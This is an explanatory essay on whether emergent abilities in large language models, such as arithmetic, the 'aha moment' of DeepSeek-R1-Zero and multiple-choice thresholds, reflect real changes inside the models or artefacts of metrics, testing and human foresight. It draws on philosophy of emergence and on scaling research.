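# Unexpected emergent behaviour in large trained networks: a real phenomenon or a failure of human foresight

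## What is being asked, and what "emergent" means

Large neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, often do things their builders did not expect. A network trained only to continue text may also add numbers, write computer code or translate. Researchers, journalists and legislators commonly call such behaviour "emergent". The word comes from the study of complex systems, where it describes wholes, such as ant colonies and market prices, that are hard to explain from their parts. Some people use it for a real event inside the network, while others suspect it describes only a human failure to predict the behaviour.

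An *emergence claim* is the assertion that a system as a whole has a property or ability that its parts, or smaller versions of it, lack. A *surprise* is a gap between what a specified observer expected and what happened. Surprise therefore depends on both the observer and the system, so the same behaviour can surprise one person and not another. Much of the confusion comes from people who offer a surprise as evidence for an emergence claim.

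### How engineers build and train a network

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many small units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each of them by an adjustable number called a *weight*, adds up the products together with an adjustable constant *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed, simple function *f*:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for *f* turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums alone. This matters because, as Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, layers that only multiplied and added would be mathematically equivalent to a single layer, however many were stacked. Nothing about a single unit is mysterious, and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the first networks of this general kind in 1943. A large language model, a network that produces text, has billions of weights or more.

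Nobody sets those weights by hand. They start as random numbers. During training the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one). The *loss* measures how far off it was. For a single token the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. A *p* of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a *p* of 0.25 gives 1.39, and certainty about the right token gives zero. The average over a great deal of text is the *pre-training loss*, and lower is better. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly, and *gradient descent* moves each weight a small step downhill:

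new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. *Scale* means the size of the model, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. The *random seed* is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Havlík cites experiments by Summers and Dinneen (2021) in which changing one starting weight by about one ten-billionth could alter the result as much as choosing a new random set of starting weights.

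The builders design the arrangement of the units, the loss and the rule for updating the weights, and they choose the data. They do not write the behaviour that results. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that trained language models learn that apples grow on trees and that the verb "bring" needs an object, although no programmer enters either. It concludes that every ability of a neural network is emergent. That use of the word is defensible, but it cannot help with the present question because it does not distinguish abilities that surprised a model's makers from those that surprise nobody, such as spelling.

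### What people mean by the word

Calling a behaviour emergent can mean that nobody explicitly trained the network for it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, find this usage in studies of legal reasoning, analogy and numerical understanding in language models. The most cited definition, however, comes from Jason Wei and colleagues, who in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Taken literally, this definition doesn't require the ability to appear suddenly or unpredictably. But as CSET notes, Wei and colleagues excluded gradual improvement elsewhere in the paper, and they also claimed that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict these abilities. Many later writers have treated suddenness and unpredictability as central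 to the definition.

Krakauer and colleagues want to keep the remaining meaning. In complexity science, a property is emergent when the system has organised itself so that a few higher-level variables predict its behaviour without the microscopic details. Emergence in this sense need not be abrupt or surprising. For example, an engineer studying how water moves through a pipe can use pressure and total mass and ignore the positions of individual molecules. Replacing many details with a few variables in this way is called *coarse-graining*.

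Three-digit addition shows how much these meanings can differ. Krakauer and colleagues report that a model with 6 billion parameters (the weights and constants together) got 1% of such sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and a model with 175 billion got 80%. Nobody had trained the models specifically to add, but ordinary text contains plenty of sums, so whether they learned addition without being explicitly trained to do it depends partly on what "explicitly" means. If 8% counts as lacking the ability, the two smaller models lacked it and the largest had it.

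Whether the ability came *suddenly* is much less clear from these numbers, because the largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the next and there are no scores in between. Whether it was *unpredictable* depends on the method of prediction. A straight line through the first two scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, gives about 32% for the largest model, which is far too low. If the score instead multiplied by eight with each equal step on that logarithmic axis, as it did between the first two models, it would reach 100% long before 175 billion parameters. Neither forecast is reliable, since each uses only two data points, but they miss in opposite directions, and saying only that "the jump could not have been predicted" leaves that out. The scores give no information about higher-level variables. The large model might carry digits from column to column or might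 rely on many partial patterns, and only someone who looked inside it could tell.

Outside computing, too, an ability can be emergent in one sense but not in another. CSET compares professional basketball players with their five-year-old selves. The players have an ability they lacked at five, which satisfies the literal definition of Wei and colleagues, but they gained it through years of small improvements and explicit training.

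### The older dispute about wholes and parts

Philosophers and physicists were arguing about emergence well before anyone trained a network. In 1925 the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad described it as the case where the behaviour of a whole "could not, even in theory, be deduced from the most complete knowledge" of its components. His example was common salt, whose behaviour, as far as he knew, nobody could deduce from the properties of sodium and chlorine. He admitted that he had no conclusive example. Cooper (2011) recounts in *Definability in the Real Universe* that within a few years Paul Dirac and others had developed the quantum mechanics that explains much of chemistry through interactions between subatomic particles, and the reputation of Broad's school never fully recovered.

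The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, gives the labels that most people now use. A phenomenon is *strongly* emergent if truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and *weakly* emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. CSET rules out strong emergence for the abilities of neural networks, and this seems right. Once training has fixed the weights, the output follows from the input by arithmetic, apart from the randomness that engineers add when they sample text. Havlík describes emergent phenomena as a new order of existence with its own laws, but he too accepts that a network with fixed weights is deterministic. He argues that complexity makes prediction practically impossible, which supports only weak emergence.

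The physicist Philip Anderson's position in "More Is Different" (1972) does not depend on the strong kind of emergence. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone who knows those laws can therefore start from them and reconstruct the world, because large collections of particles show kinds of order that have to be understood on their own terms. One of his examples was superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials. By his account, physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it about thirty years before they did.

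In 1948 the philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim gave a more deflationary answer. They thought the question "is this property emergent?" was incomplete without three further pieces of information.

- *What counts as a part.* Adding up the volumes of the bricks gives the volume of a brick wall. Adding up the volumes of its molecules does not.
- *Which attributes of the parts one may use.* Without a restriction the idea becomes empty, since one property of hydrogen is that it forms a transparent liquid when suitably combined with oxygen. Anyone who may use *that* property can deduce that water is liquid.
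- *Which theory is available.* A chemist who knows how the atoms of a certain lactic acid are arranged can predict that a solution of it will rotate polarised light, but only with the help of a law that links that arrangement to the rotation.

Hempel and Oppenheim call a property *W* of an object emergent relative to a theory *T*, a part relation *Pt* and a class of attributes *G* if nobody can use *T* to deduce *W* from a description of the object's *Pt*-parts in terms of *G*. Emergence then reflects the limits of knowledge at a given time and is "not an ontological trait inherent in some phenomena". A later theory may make the property deducible, and it would then no longer be emergent relative to that theory. Broad's followers could reply that some properties were at least unpredictable before anyone had observed them. Hempel and Oppenheim cited Dmitri Mendeleev as a counterexample. In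 1871 he used regularities among the known elements to predict an unknown one and several of its properties. Chemists discovered that element, germanium, in 1886.

Their scheme fits neural networks rather well. Let the parts be single units, let the attributes include every weight and connection, and let the theory be arithmetic. Then no output of the network is emergent, because anyone with enough computing power can work it out. Someone who knows only the model's planned size, and the usual trend of loss with size, is in a very different position, and for that person a great deal may be emergent. (Whether working out the answer by running the whole system should count as prediction is a further matter, and the philosopher Mark Bedau built his own criterion for weak emergence on it.)

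The scheme leaves out the question of whether a property is still emergent once it has been explained. Physicists can now explain why water is liquid, but water is still liquid, a single molecule of it still is not, and engineers still describe it using pressure and flow. Anderson and Krakauer and colleagues consider those facts the interesting ones, and explaining them doesn't change them. For Hempel and Oppenheim, the liquidity stopped being emergent once a theory explained it. The two camps can agree on every fact about water because they use the word "emergent" for different things.

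### A test that relies on surprise

Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software and robots, met the same difficulty in the 1990s. The roboticist Ronald Arkin asked in 1998 whether the surprise that such systems give their designers comes from a shortcoming in the analysis of the building blocks or from something else, which is close to the question here. A year later Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed to stop hunting for a definition and to use a practical test, on the model of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. It has three conditions:

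1. *Design.* A designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language L₁.
2. *Observation.* An observer who fully knows the design describes the global behaviour of the running system in a different language, L₂.
3. *Surprise.* The causal link from the interactions in L₁ to the behaviour in L₂ is not obvious to that observer.

Langton's ant, a dot that moves on a grid of black and white cells, passes Ronald and colleagues' test. On a black cell it paints the cell white and turns left; on a white cell it paints the cell black and turns right. Those two rules are all of L₁, yet people who know them are still surprised when, over tens of thousands of moves, the ant builds a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that continues indefinitely. A robot that follows walls fails the test. Its designer gave it one routine for avoiding obstacles and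 another for seeking walls. Neither routine contains the description "following a wall", but an observer who knows both can easily foresee the behaviour. Ronald and colleagues therefore require more than a new vocabulary at the higher level, though others in their field considered that enough.

Craig Reynolds's simulated flock of birds, presented in 1987, is an awkward case. Each bird steers by three rules: keep clear of close neighbours, match their average heading, and move toward their average position. The flock parts around an obstacle and rejoins on the far side. Ronald and colleagues judged it a clear case of emergence when it was presented, but thought that by 1999 it arguably no longer passed their test, because the technique had become routine in computer graphics. If the verdict changed while the birds' rules and flight stayed the same, the test depended on the audience at least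 as much as on the birds.

Ronald and colleagues anticipated this and accepted it. They remarked that people are easy to surprise, as any novice magician knows, and argued that the test should depend on how hard the observer has to work before the surprise goes away. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) then applied the test to neural networks that classify patterns such as handwritten characters. Here L₁ consists of units, connections and weights, and L₂ of inputs and the classes assigned to them. Ronald and Sipper concluded that such networks pass, since even an observer who knows every weight cannot fully explain why the network can classify unfamiliar characters, or predict its answers without doing the exact computation. This surprise lasts longer than surprise at a magic trick, but they expected that emergence of this sort "subsides" as engineers gain years of experience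 with a method.

Lasting surprise is a better criterion than initial surprise, but it still measures observers' understanding. A surprise might persist because the system is organised in an unusual way, or because few people have studied it. Brodu, in *A Synthesis and a Practical Approach to Complex Systems*, observes that researchers call behaviour "emergent" whenever they cannot relate the large-scale behaviour to the small-scale parts, for reasons that range from ignorance of a hidden relation to uncomputability. The test cannot distinguish these cases. It did come with the useful suggestion that anyone who wants to diagnose emergence from a broken expectation should write the expectation down beforehand.

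### Two questions in place of one

Unexpected behaviour can be both a real phenomenon and a failure of foresight, so the title question is better split in two. The first question is whether something changed in the system. Answering it requires a stated comparison, such as before and after training, or between a small model and a large one. The second is whether a given observer could have foreseen the behaviour. Answering it requires stating who the observer is and what information and theory they had, as Hempel and Oppenheim would insist. Whether the observer *did* foresee the behaviour is a separate question, because people overlook things they could have worked out.

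All four pairs of answers occur in ordinary life. Water left in a freezer turns solid overnight, which is a real change of organisation that everyone in the house could have foreseen. A key opens the same lock as yesterday; nothing has changed and nobody is surprised. Someone buys an old desk at an auction and finds a hidden drawer a month later. The desk has not changed since the sale, and the buyer had no way to foresee the drawer, although the joiner who made the desk could have told them about it.

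A bottle of very pure water illustrates the remaining pair. Left undisturbed in a freezer for a couple of hours, the water can stay liquid below its freezing point. Someone who has never heard of this picks up the bottle, knocks it against the shelf, and watches the water turn to ice within seconds. The change is real, and the person could not have foreseen it from what they knew. A week later they do it again on purpose, and the water freezes just as abruptly.

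## Measurements that make gradual progress look sudden

The addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% come from OpenAI's GPT-3 family of language models, presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The researchers tested each model on 2,000 random sums, with a few solved examples in the prompt, and accepted only exactly correct answers. They also searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit sums and found only 17, so the largest model can't have memorised many of its answers. Its mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

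Addition scores stay near zero as model size grows by several orders of magnitude, then rise sharply. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, used this pattern to argue that specific abilities can arrive abruptly even though the average loss falls very regularly with scale. They compared the loss to a seasonal average and a single task to the daily weather, which is harder to forecast. They also cited DeepMind's Gopher models, which were tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%. The models scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters, but 60% at 280 billion.

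A year later three researchers at Stanford proposed that many of these jumps come from the way people score the answers.

### From one right token to a whole right answer

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the loss on a single token. For illustration they let it fall as a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

loss(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^α, with *c* > 0 and α < 0

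Since the loss is −ln *p*, the probability *p* of the right token is exp(−loss), which climbs smoothly towards 1 as *N* grows. Now suppose that the answer is *L* tokens long and that the researcher uses *exact match*, a score that counts an answer as right only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a right answer is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times:

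accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance *p* of each right token | Loss per token | Average number of right tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 7.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 gives the model two more correct tokens but hardly changes exact match, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 gives less than one more correct token and adds 55 percentage points. Someone who saw only the last column would think the breakthrough came after most of the improvement had already happened.

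*Token edit distance*, by contrast, gives partial credit. It counts the tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. Its average is roughly *L*(1 − *p*), which is 5, 3, 1 and 0.1 for the four rows. This average falls linearly as *p* rises, so improvement is visible at every stage.

The formula fits the addition scores better than one might expect, with a steady fall in loss producing roughly the 80% score of the largest model. If accuracy is *p*^*L* and the loss follows a power law, then −ln(accuracy) also follows a power law, whatever the value of *L*. For the two smaller models, −ln(accuracy) falls from 4.6 to 2.5 as size roughly doubles, which gives an α of about −0.78. Continuing the same power law to 175 billion parameters gives 0.34, or an accuracy of 72%. This is much closer to the actual 80% than the estimates from a straight line or repeated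 multiplication by eight. The estimate rests on only two points, and a first score of 0.5% or 1.5% instead of 1% would change it to 81% or 63%. It was also calculated after the result was known.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that in reality tokens are not independent and *p* is not constant. If a model tended to get all the tokens of an answer right together or wrong together, exact match would be close to *p*, and the length of the answer would make little difference. GPT-3's scores on longer sums also show that *p* varies with the task. The largest model got 80% of three-digit additions right, about 25% of four-digit ones and 9–10% of five-digit ones. If each answer is counted as having as many digits as the numbers added, those scores imply that the chance of getting each digit right was about 93%, 71% and 62%. Because this chance fell as the sums got longer, the length of the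 answer alone cannot explain the drop in scores.

### Rescoring old results and making new jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. They had the models that OpenAI then offered to the public multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, and scored the same answers in two ways. Performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply at the largest model size when scored by exact match, but improved steadily when scored by token edit distance. Since the answers were identical, the scoring must have caused the difference.

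Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks, and reasoned that a real jump in ability should be visible under any reasonable metric. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench's contributors preferred, at most five showed possible jumps. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the entries used one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice grade. The multiple-choice grade gives a full mark if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and zero otherwise, so a shift from 24% to 26% on that option can turn a zero into a full mark. The 92% figure is suggestive, but its weight depends on how many tasks use those two metrics. As a more direct check, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the public BIG-bench outputs of LaMDA, a family of Google models. The jumps disappeared when they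 replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, a continuous measure.

Finally, they produced sudden jumps in tasks where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of various sizes to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly on single images, but abruptly when the score required every image in a short sequence to be right. These demonstrations prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that a metric created any particular jump in a language model. The rescored arithmetic is much better evidence for that.

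Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) had already warned in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, the paper that made the idea famous, that scoring long answers by exact match might make small, compounding improvements look like emergence. They doubted that this fully explained emergence, partly because some jumps persisted under BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for sharing words or phrases with a reference answer. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues weaken that argument. Both metrics fell steeply when the chance of an error on each token rose only slightly, so a metric can give partial credit and still change abruptly.

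Another observation by Wei and colleagues is harder to explain as an effect of measurement. They plotted LaMDA's loss on the right answer for six BIG-bench tasks. On all six, the loss improved among small models whose accuracy was flat, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. On the three tasks that required written answers, however, the loss also had an "elbow" at the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply. Wei later pointed to one of these tasks, converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, because its elbow is large. Loss is already a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring cannot have caused the elbow.

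### Successes too rare for the test

A model may also score zero because the test has too few problems to detect a low success rate. If a model solves a fraction *q* of all possible problems, the chance that it solves none of *n* random ones is (1 − *q*)^*n*. A model that solves one problem in 10,000 would score zero on a test of 2,000 problems about 82% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test problems for both arithmetic tasks and found that every GPT-3 model they tried did better than chance, even when scored by exact match.

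Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, went much further by drawing many answers to the same question. Their method, PassUntil, randomly samples answers from the model one at a time, checks each, and stops once *r* have passed. The estimated success rate is *r*/*K*, where *K* is the number of attempts. With *r* set to 1, a model whose first correct answer comes on the 4,000th attempt gets 0.00025, where an ordinary test would almost certainly have given it zero. They set *r* to 1 or 2 and capped *K* at a large number such as 100,000.

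These estimates are rough. With *r* = 1, estimates of very small rates are also too high on average, because a lucky early success raises the estimate far more than a long wait lowers it. For a true rate of one in 10,000, the average estimate would be about nine times too high. This bias affects the height of the curve more than whether it shows small models improving with size.

Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and tested them on writing code, answering questions about dates, and naming a film from a string of emojis, a standard example of an emergent ability. They found that success rates that began around one in 100,000 rose steadily with model size, and that −ln(success rate) roughly followed a power law, the same relation that fits the addition scores. They also used this relation to forecast the scores of their largest model. Unlike edit distance, PassUntil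 keeps the original standard of success, so a critic who considers partial credit irrelevant can still accept this result.

Not every task followed the power law. Hu and colleagues also tested models on eight tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five of them, the success rate grew smoothly from almost nothing, but the growth sped up as the models got larger, which they called *accelerated emergence*. On the other three, the smallest models had too few successes to tell. A task that merely needs several steps would not produce this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if the success rate of each step follows the power law, improvement on the whole chain slows down relative to that law, because gains on the easy steps come early and the hardest step limits progress later. The evidence for acceleration is tentative because each task had only 20 questions.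 Their proposed explanation, that several mechanisms inside the network compete to solve the problem, is also tentative because they tested it only by fitting curves. If the acceleration is real, someone who extrapolated from the small models would underestimate the large ones even after measuring success rates perfectly.

### Tasks that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

PassUntil works only on tasks where guessing scores zero. It doesn't help with multiple-choice exams, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, which hides any slight improvement. The most direct challenge to the measurement explanation comes from exams of this kind.

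Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. Size alone is a poor guide to how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less. The researchers trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. They also trained 28 smaller models on 500 billion tokens or fewer. They used nearly the same design and the same mixture of English and Chinese text for all the models, and tested them on the same 12 sets of questions.

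Models of different sizes that had reached the same loss got about the same scores. On eight of the test sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. None of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on any of the four, so a researcher who had trained only those models would have seen no progress on them.

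To find out whether all-or-nothing marking was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that the model gave to the right option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, which might look like a point for Schaeffer and colleagues, but Du and colleagues explain why it need not be progress. The Brier score takes the difference between each predicted probability and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), squares it, and adds up the squares, so lower is better. Consider two models that ignore the question entirely:

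- One always puts all its probability on option A. It scores 0 when A is right and 2 when A is wrong, for an average of 1.5 if the right answers are evenly spread.
- The other gives each of the four options 25%. It always scores 0.75.

A model can halve its error from 1.5 to 0.75 without any knowledge of the subject. Du and colleagues saw this kind of improvement before the threshold, and the models beat 0.75 only after it.

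Du and colleagues think the same thing happened in the LaMDA results. They suspect that those Brier scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest model did better than a uniform guess on the four tasks shown. Although this is a guess about someone else's calculation, it agrees with what Wei and colleagues had noticed on three multiple-choice tasks. There, larger models at first gave higher average log-probabilities to both the right and the wrong answers. The two separated only at a certain scale, where accuracy also rose. A smooth curve is therefore informative only if its metric measures the ability in question.

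I think the threshold on the two exams is real for these models, although scores climb gradually rather than jump once the loss falls below 2.2. On the mathematics problems, Du and colleagues used only exact match, so the *p*^*L* explanation remains possible there. The value 2.2 is specific to their text and tokens and does not carry over to models trained on something else. Because they trained each model once, their results can't show whether repeated runs would split into clusters of successes and failures, as some experiments with many random seeds have found under continuous metrics.

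### When only a complete answer is useful

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that many abrupt curves become smooth under another metric, but denies that this makes every emergent ability a mirage. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump rises steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both descriptions are correct, but in a race the athlete has to clear the hurdle.

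Barak thinks many real tasks resemble the hurdle because they require a chain of steps in which one mistake can ruin everything after it. A program with 100 independent steps, each 95% likely to succeed, finishes correctly 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes correctly 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. The same compounding that Schaeffer and colleagues use to explain the jump in scores would produce a real jump in the number of jobs completed.

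Wei similarly sees little point in giving partial credit for answering 37 to 15 + 23, even though 37 is closer than −2.591, because the person asking wants 38. That is right for sums, but it may not hold for other uses of language models. A bank account number with one wrong digit is also worthless, but a rough translation with one wrong word in ten is often worth having. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric may depend on what people want, and knew of no study of whether human judgements have thresholds of this kind.

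Barak also argues that the *p*^*L* formula often can't be used to predict what a model will do. It requires knowing what the steps are and how often the model gets each of them right, and for many tasks nobody knows how to break the work into steps until someone has solved it. A developer might therefore predict a model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the computing power could not. Wei likewise argued that a smooth substitute metric becomes important when it lets people predict the score they care about, and he had seen no substantial evidence that one did. The results of Hu and colleagues are some evidence that one can, for small models and a handful of tasks.

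### Which emergence claims survive

A jump in exact-match scores does not imply a jump in the underlying probability of a right answer. People made that inference most often about GPT-3's arithmetic, but the published scores can now be explained without a sudden change in that probability. The same evidence shows that the smaller models had a slight ability to add, which the tests were too coarse to detect.

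Schaeffer and colleagues claim in their paper only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", and they do not deny that language models can have other emergent abilities. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The evidence supports only the paper's weaker claim.

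The *p*^*L* argument also cannot explain curves that fall before they rise. A larger *p* always gives a larger *p*^*L*, so exact match cannot turn steady improvement into decline. Wei points to tasks on which performance got worse over several increases in model size and then suddenly improved.

A smooth rise in the probability of the correct answer doesn't show whether the model has changed how it answers, which is closer to what Krakauer and colleagues mean by emergence. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), researchers asked GPT-3 models of increasing size who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The loss on the correct answers improved smoothly. The smallest models gave the correct names almost no probability. Larger ones gave George Washington most of the probability for both questions, as though they were responding only to the request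 for a president. Only a still larger model distinguished "first" from "second".

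## Abilities that were present before anyone tested for them

The language-model scores discussed so far depend partly on how the models were prompted. A different prompt can raise a score without changing the model's weights. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting or by light further training. If elicitation works on an old model, that model already had the ability that surprised people in its successor, and people had not yet found a good way to elicit it.

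### How a test can miss an ability

A pre-trained language model continues text, so it may follow a bare question with another question, as on an exam paper, and score zero. A few solved examples in the prompt show it the task and the format, and it continues the pattern. Researchers call this *few-shot prompting*. It relies on an ability called *in-context learning*, even though the weights do not change. GPT-3's addition scores came from prompts of this kind.

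Developers can get a similar effect from *instruction tuning*, which is further training on tasks phrased as requests, each paired with a good answer. Afterwards, users no longer need to supply examples. Because this training changes the weights, it is harder to tell whether it uncovered an ability or created one.

Another method is to have the model write out its working. The prompt "Let's think step by step" contains no information about any particular problem, yet it can turn wrong answers into right ones. Written steps reveal existing ability, but they also extend it. The network does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token, so a longer answer gives it more computing to use, and it can also read back its earlier results. The resulting ability is real but depends on the written steps, just as some people can multiply four-digit numbers only on paper.

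These methods do not work equally well on every model. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that Wei and colleagues saw large gains from instruction tuning only in models of about 100 billion parameters or more. If the same treatment does nothing for a small model, it can't by itself explain the large model's success.

An ability can also look new because the training data is too large for anyone to read. Berti and colleagues describe a study of Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. The researchers counted how often phrases from a question and its answer occurred together in that text, and compared the counts with the probabilities the models gave. On trivia questions, the correlation grew with model size and exceeded 0.35 in the largest model, but on school mathematics and translation it weakened. A larger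 model's success at trivia therefore comes partly from facts in its training text, though a correlation of 0.35 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

### Can in-context learning explain the rest?

In 2024 Sheng Lu and colleagues made the most sweeping argument of this kind, concluding that supposedly emergent abilities "result from a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge". According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks, and separated the effects of solved examples, instruction tuning and step-by-step prompts. Without solved examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. Both exceptions fit the proposed explanation, since one tested knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can recall from its training text, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense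 words, which takes knowledge of language but little reasoning.

Instruction-tuned models often succeed without examples, which seems to count against Lu and colleagues' theory. They answer that instruction tuning probably leads to implicit in-context learning, in which the instruction sets off the same process that examples would. This answer needs independent support, because if success counts as in-context learning whether or not the model is given examples, ordinary test scores could never contradict the theory.

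Berti and colleagues object that the models Lu and colleagues tested are old and that newer ones score far higher, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaching 96.4% on a set of school mathematics problems. This objection is weak because Lu and colleagues made a claim about where the abilities come from, and a high score from a heavily tuned model doesn't settle that. A better objection is that in-context learning improves with scale. If large models can use the examples and small ones can't, in-context learning is an emergent ability by the literal definition of Wei and colleagues. Lu and colleagues may then have replaced dozens of emergence claims with one, which would still be progress because a forecaster would have only one ability to foresee.

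Havlík rejects the distinction their argument relies on. He points out that a trained network without an input is a store of numbers that does nothing, so inputs are part of the working system. At the level of single units, the examples, the instructions and the problem are all patterns of activity in the input layer, and nothing distinguishes them. He concludes that an ability shown only with the help of examples still belongs to the network.

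One set of experiments in the survey supports him up to a point. Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued the training of Llama 2, a model trained mostly on English, in languages such as Basque. One version was trained only on the new language, and the other on a mix that included 20% English. The two became equally good at predicting Basque text. The researchers then tested both on small puzzles, such as picking the largest number in a list, where the model had to infer the task from examples. The version without English lost nearly all of this ability within 2,000 training steps, while the other kept over 94% of it. The two versions gave different results on identical prompts, so the ability to use examples must depend on the weights.

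However, Havlík's argument would also imply that a network knows the capital of Mongolia when the prompt supplies it, even though a correct answer would only show that the network can copy. Single units can't tell the examples from the question, but an experimenter can remove the examples, or swap them for misleading ones, and see how the answers change. A model that succeeds only with examples has the ability to do the task when given those examples. Whether that ability is new depends on how earlier models do with the same examples.

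### The "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case of an apparently new behaviour comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes attempts, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, which it had trained this way directly from a *base model*, meaning a model that has only been pre-trained. The program rewarded correct final answers and a required layout, but not any particular way of reasoning (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*).

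For each question the model made 16 attempts, and the training compared them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the layout and four are correct. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to produce text like the correct attempts. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and no attempt has an advantage. If the model gets a question right once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 has only a 1.6% chance of including a correct answer. The method therefore reinforces what the model already does at least occasionally, although practice on easier questions can make harder ones solvable later.

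During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it rechecked its work more often. While solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the beginning. DeepSeek counted uses of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek took this as evidence that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages.

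Changes in answer length make the timing harder to interpret. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and it attributes the jump in length and performance at that step to this change. The change may also have caused some of the later spikes in "wait". If the word counts are raw totals, longer answers would raise them even if the words appeared no more often per page.

Other researchers asked whether the behaviour was new. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports a test of the base model DeepSeek started from, using 500 mathematics problems and DeepSeek's own prompt. Before any reinforcement learning, the model already produced a fair number of self-reflections, including the words "aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflections were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites an attempt to reproduce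 R1-Zero in which self-reflection appeared as early as "epoch 0", the start of training. In another attempt, the model corrected itself in complex ways without writing anything like "Wait, wait".

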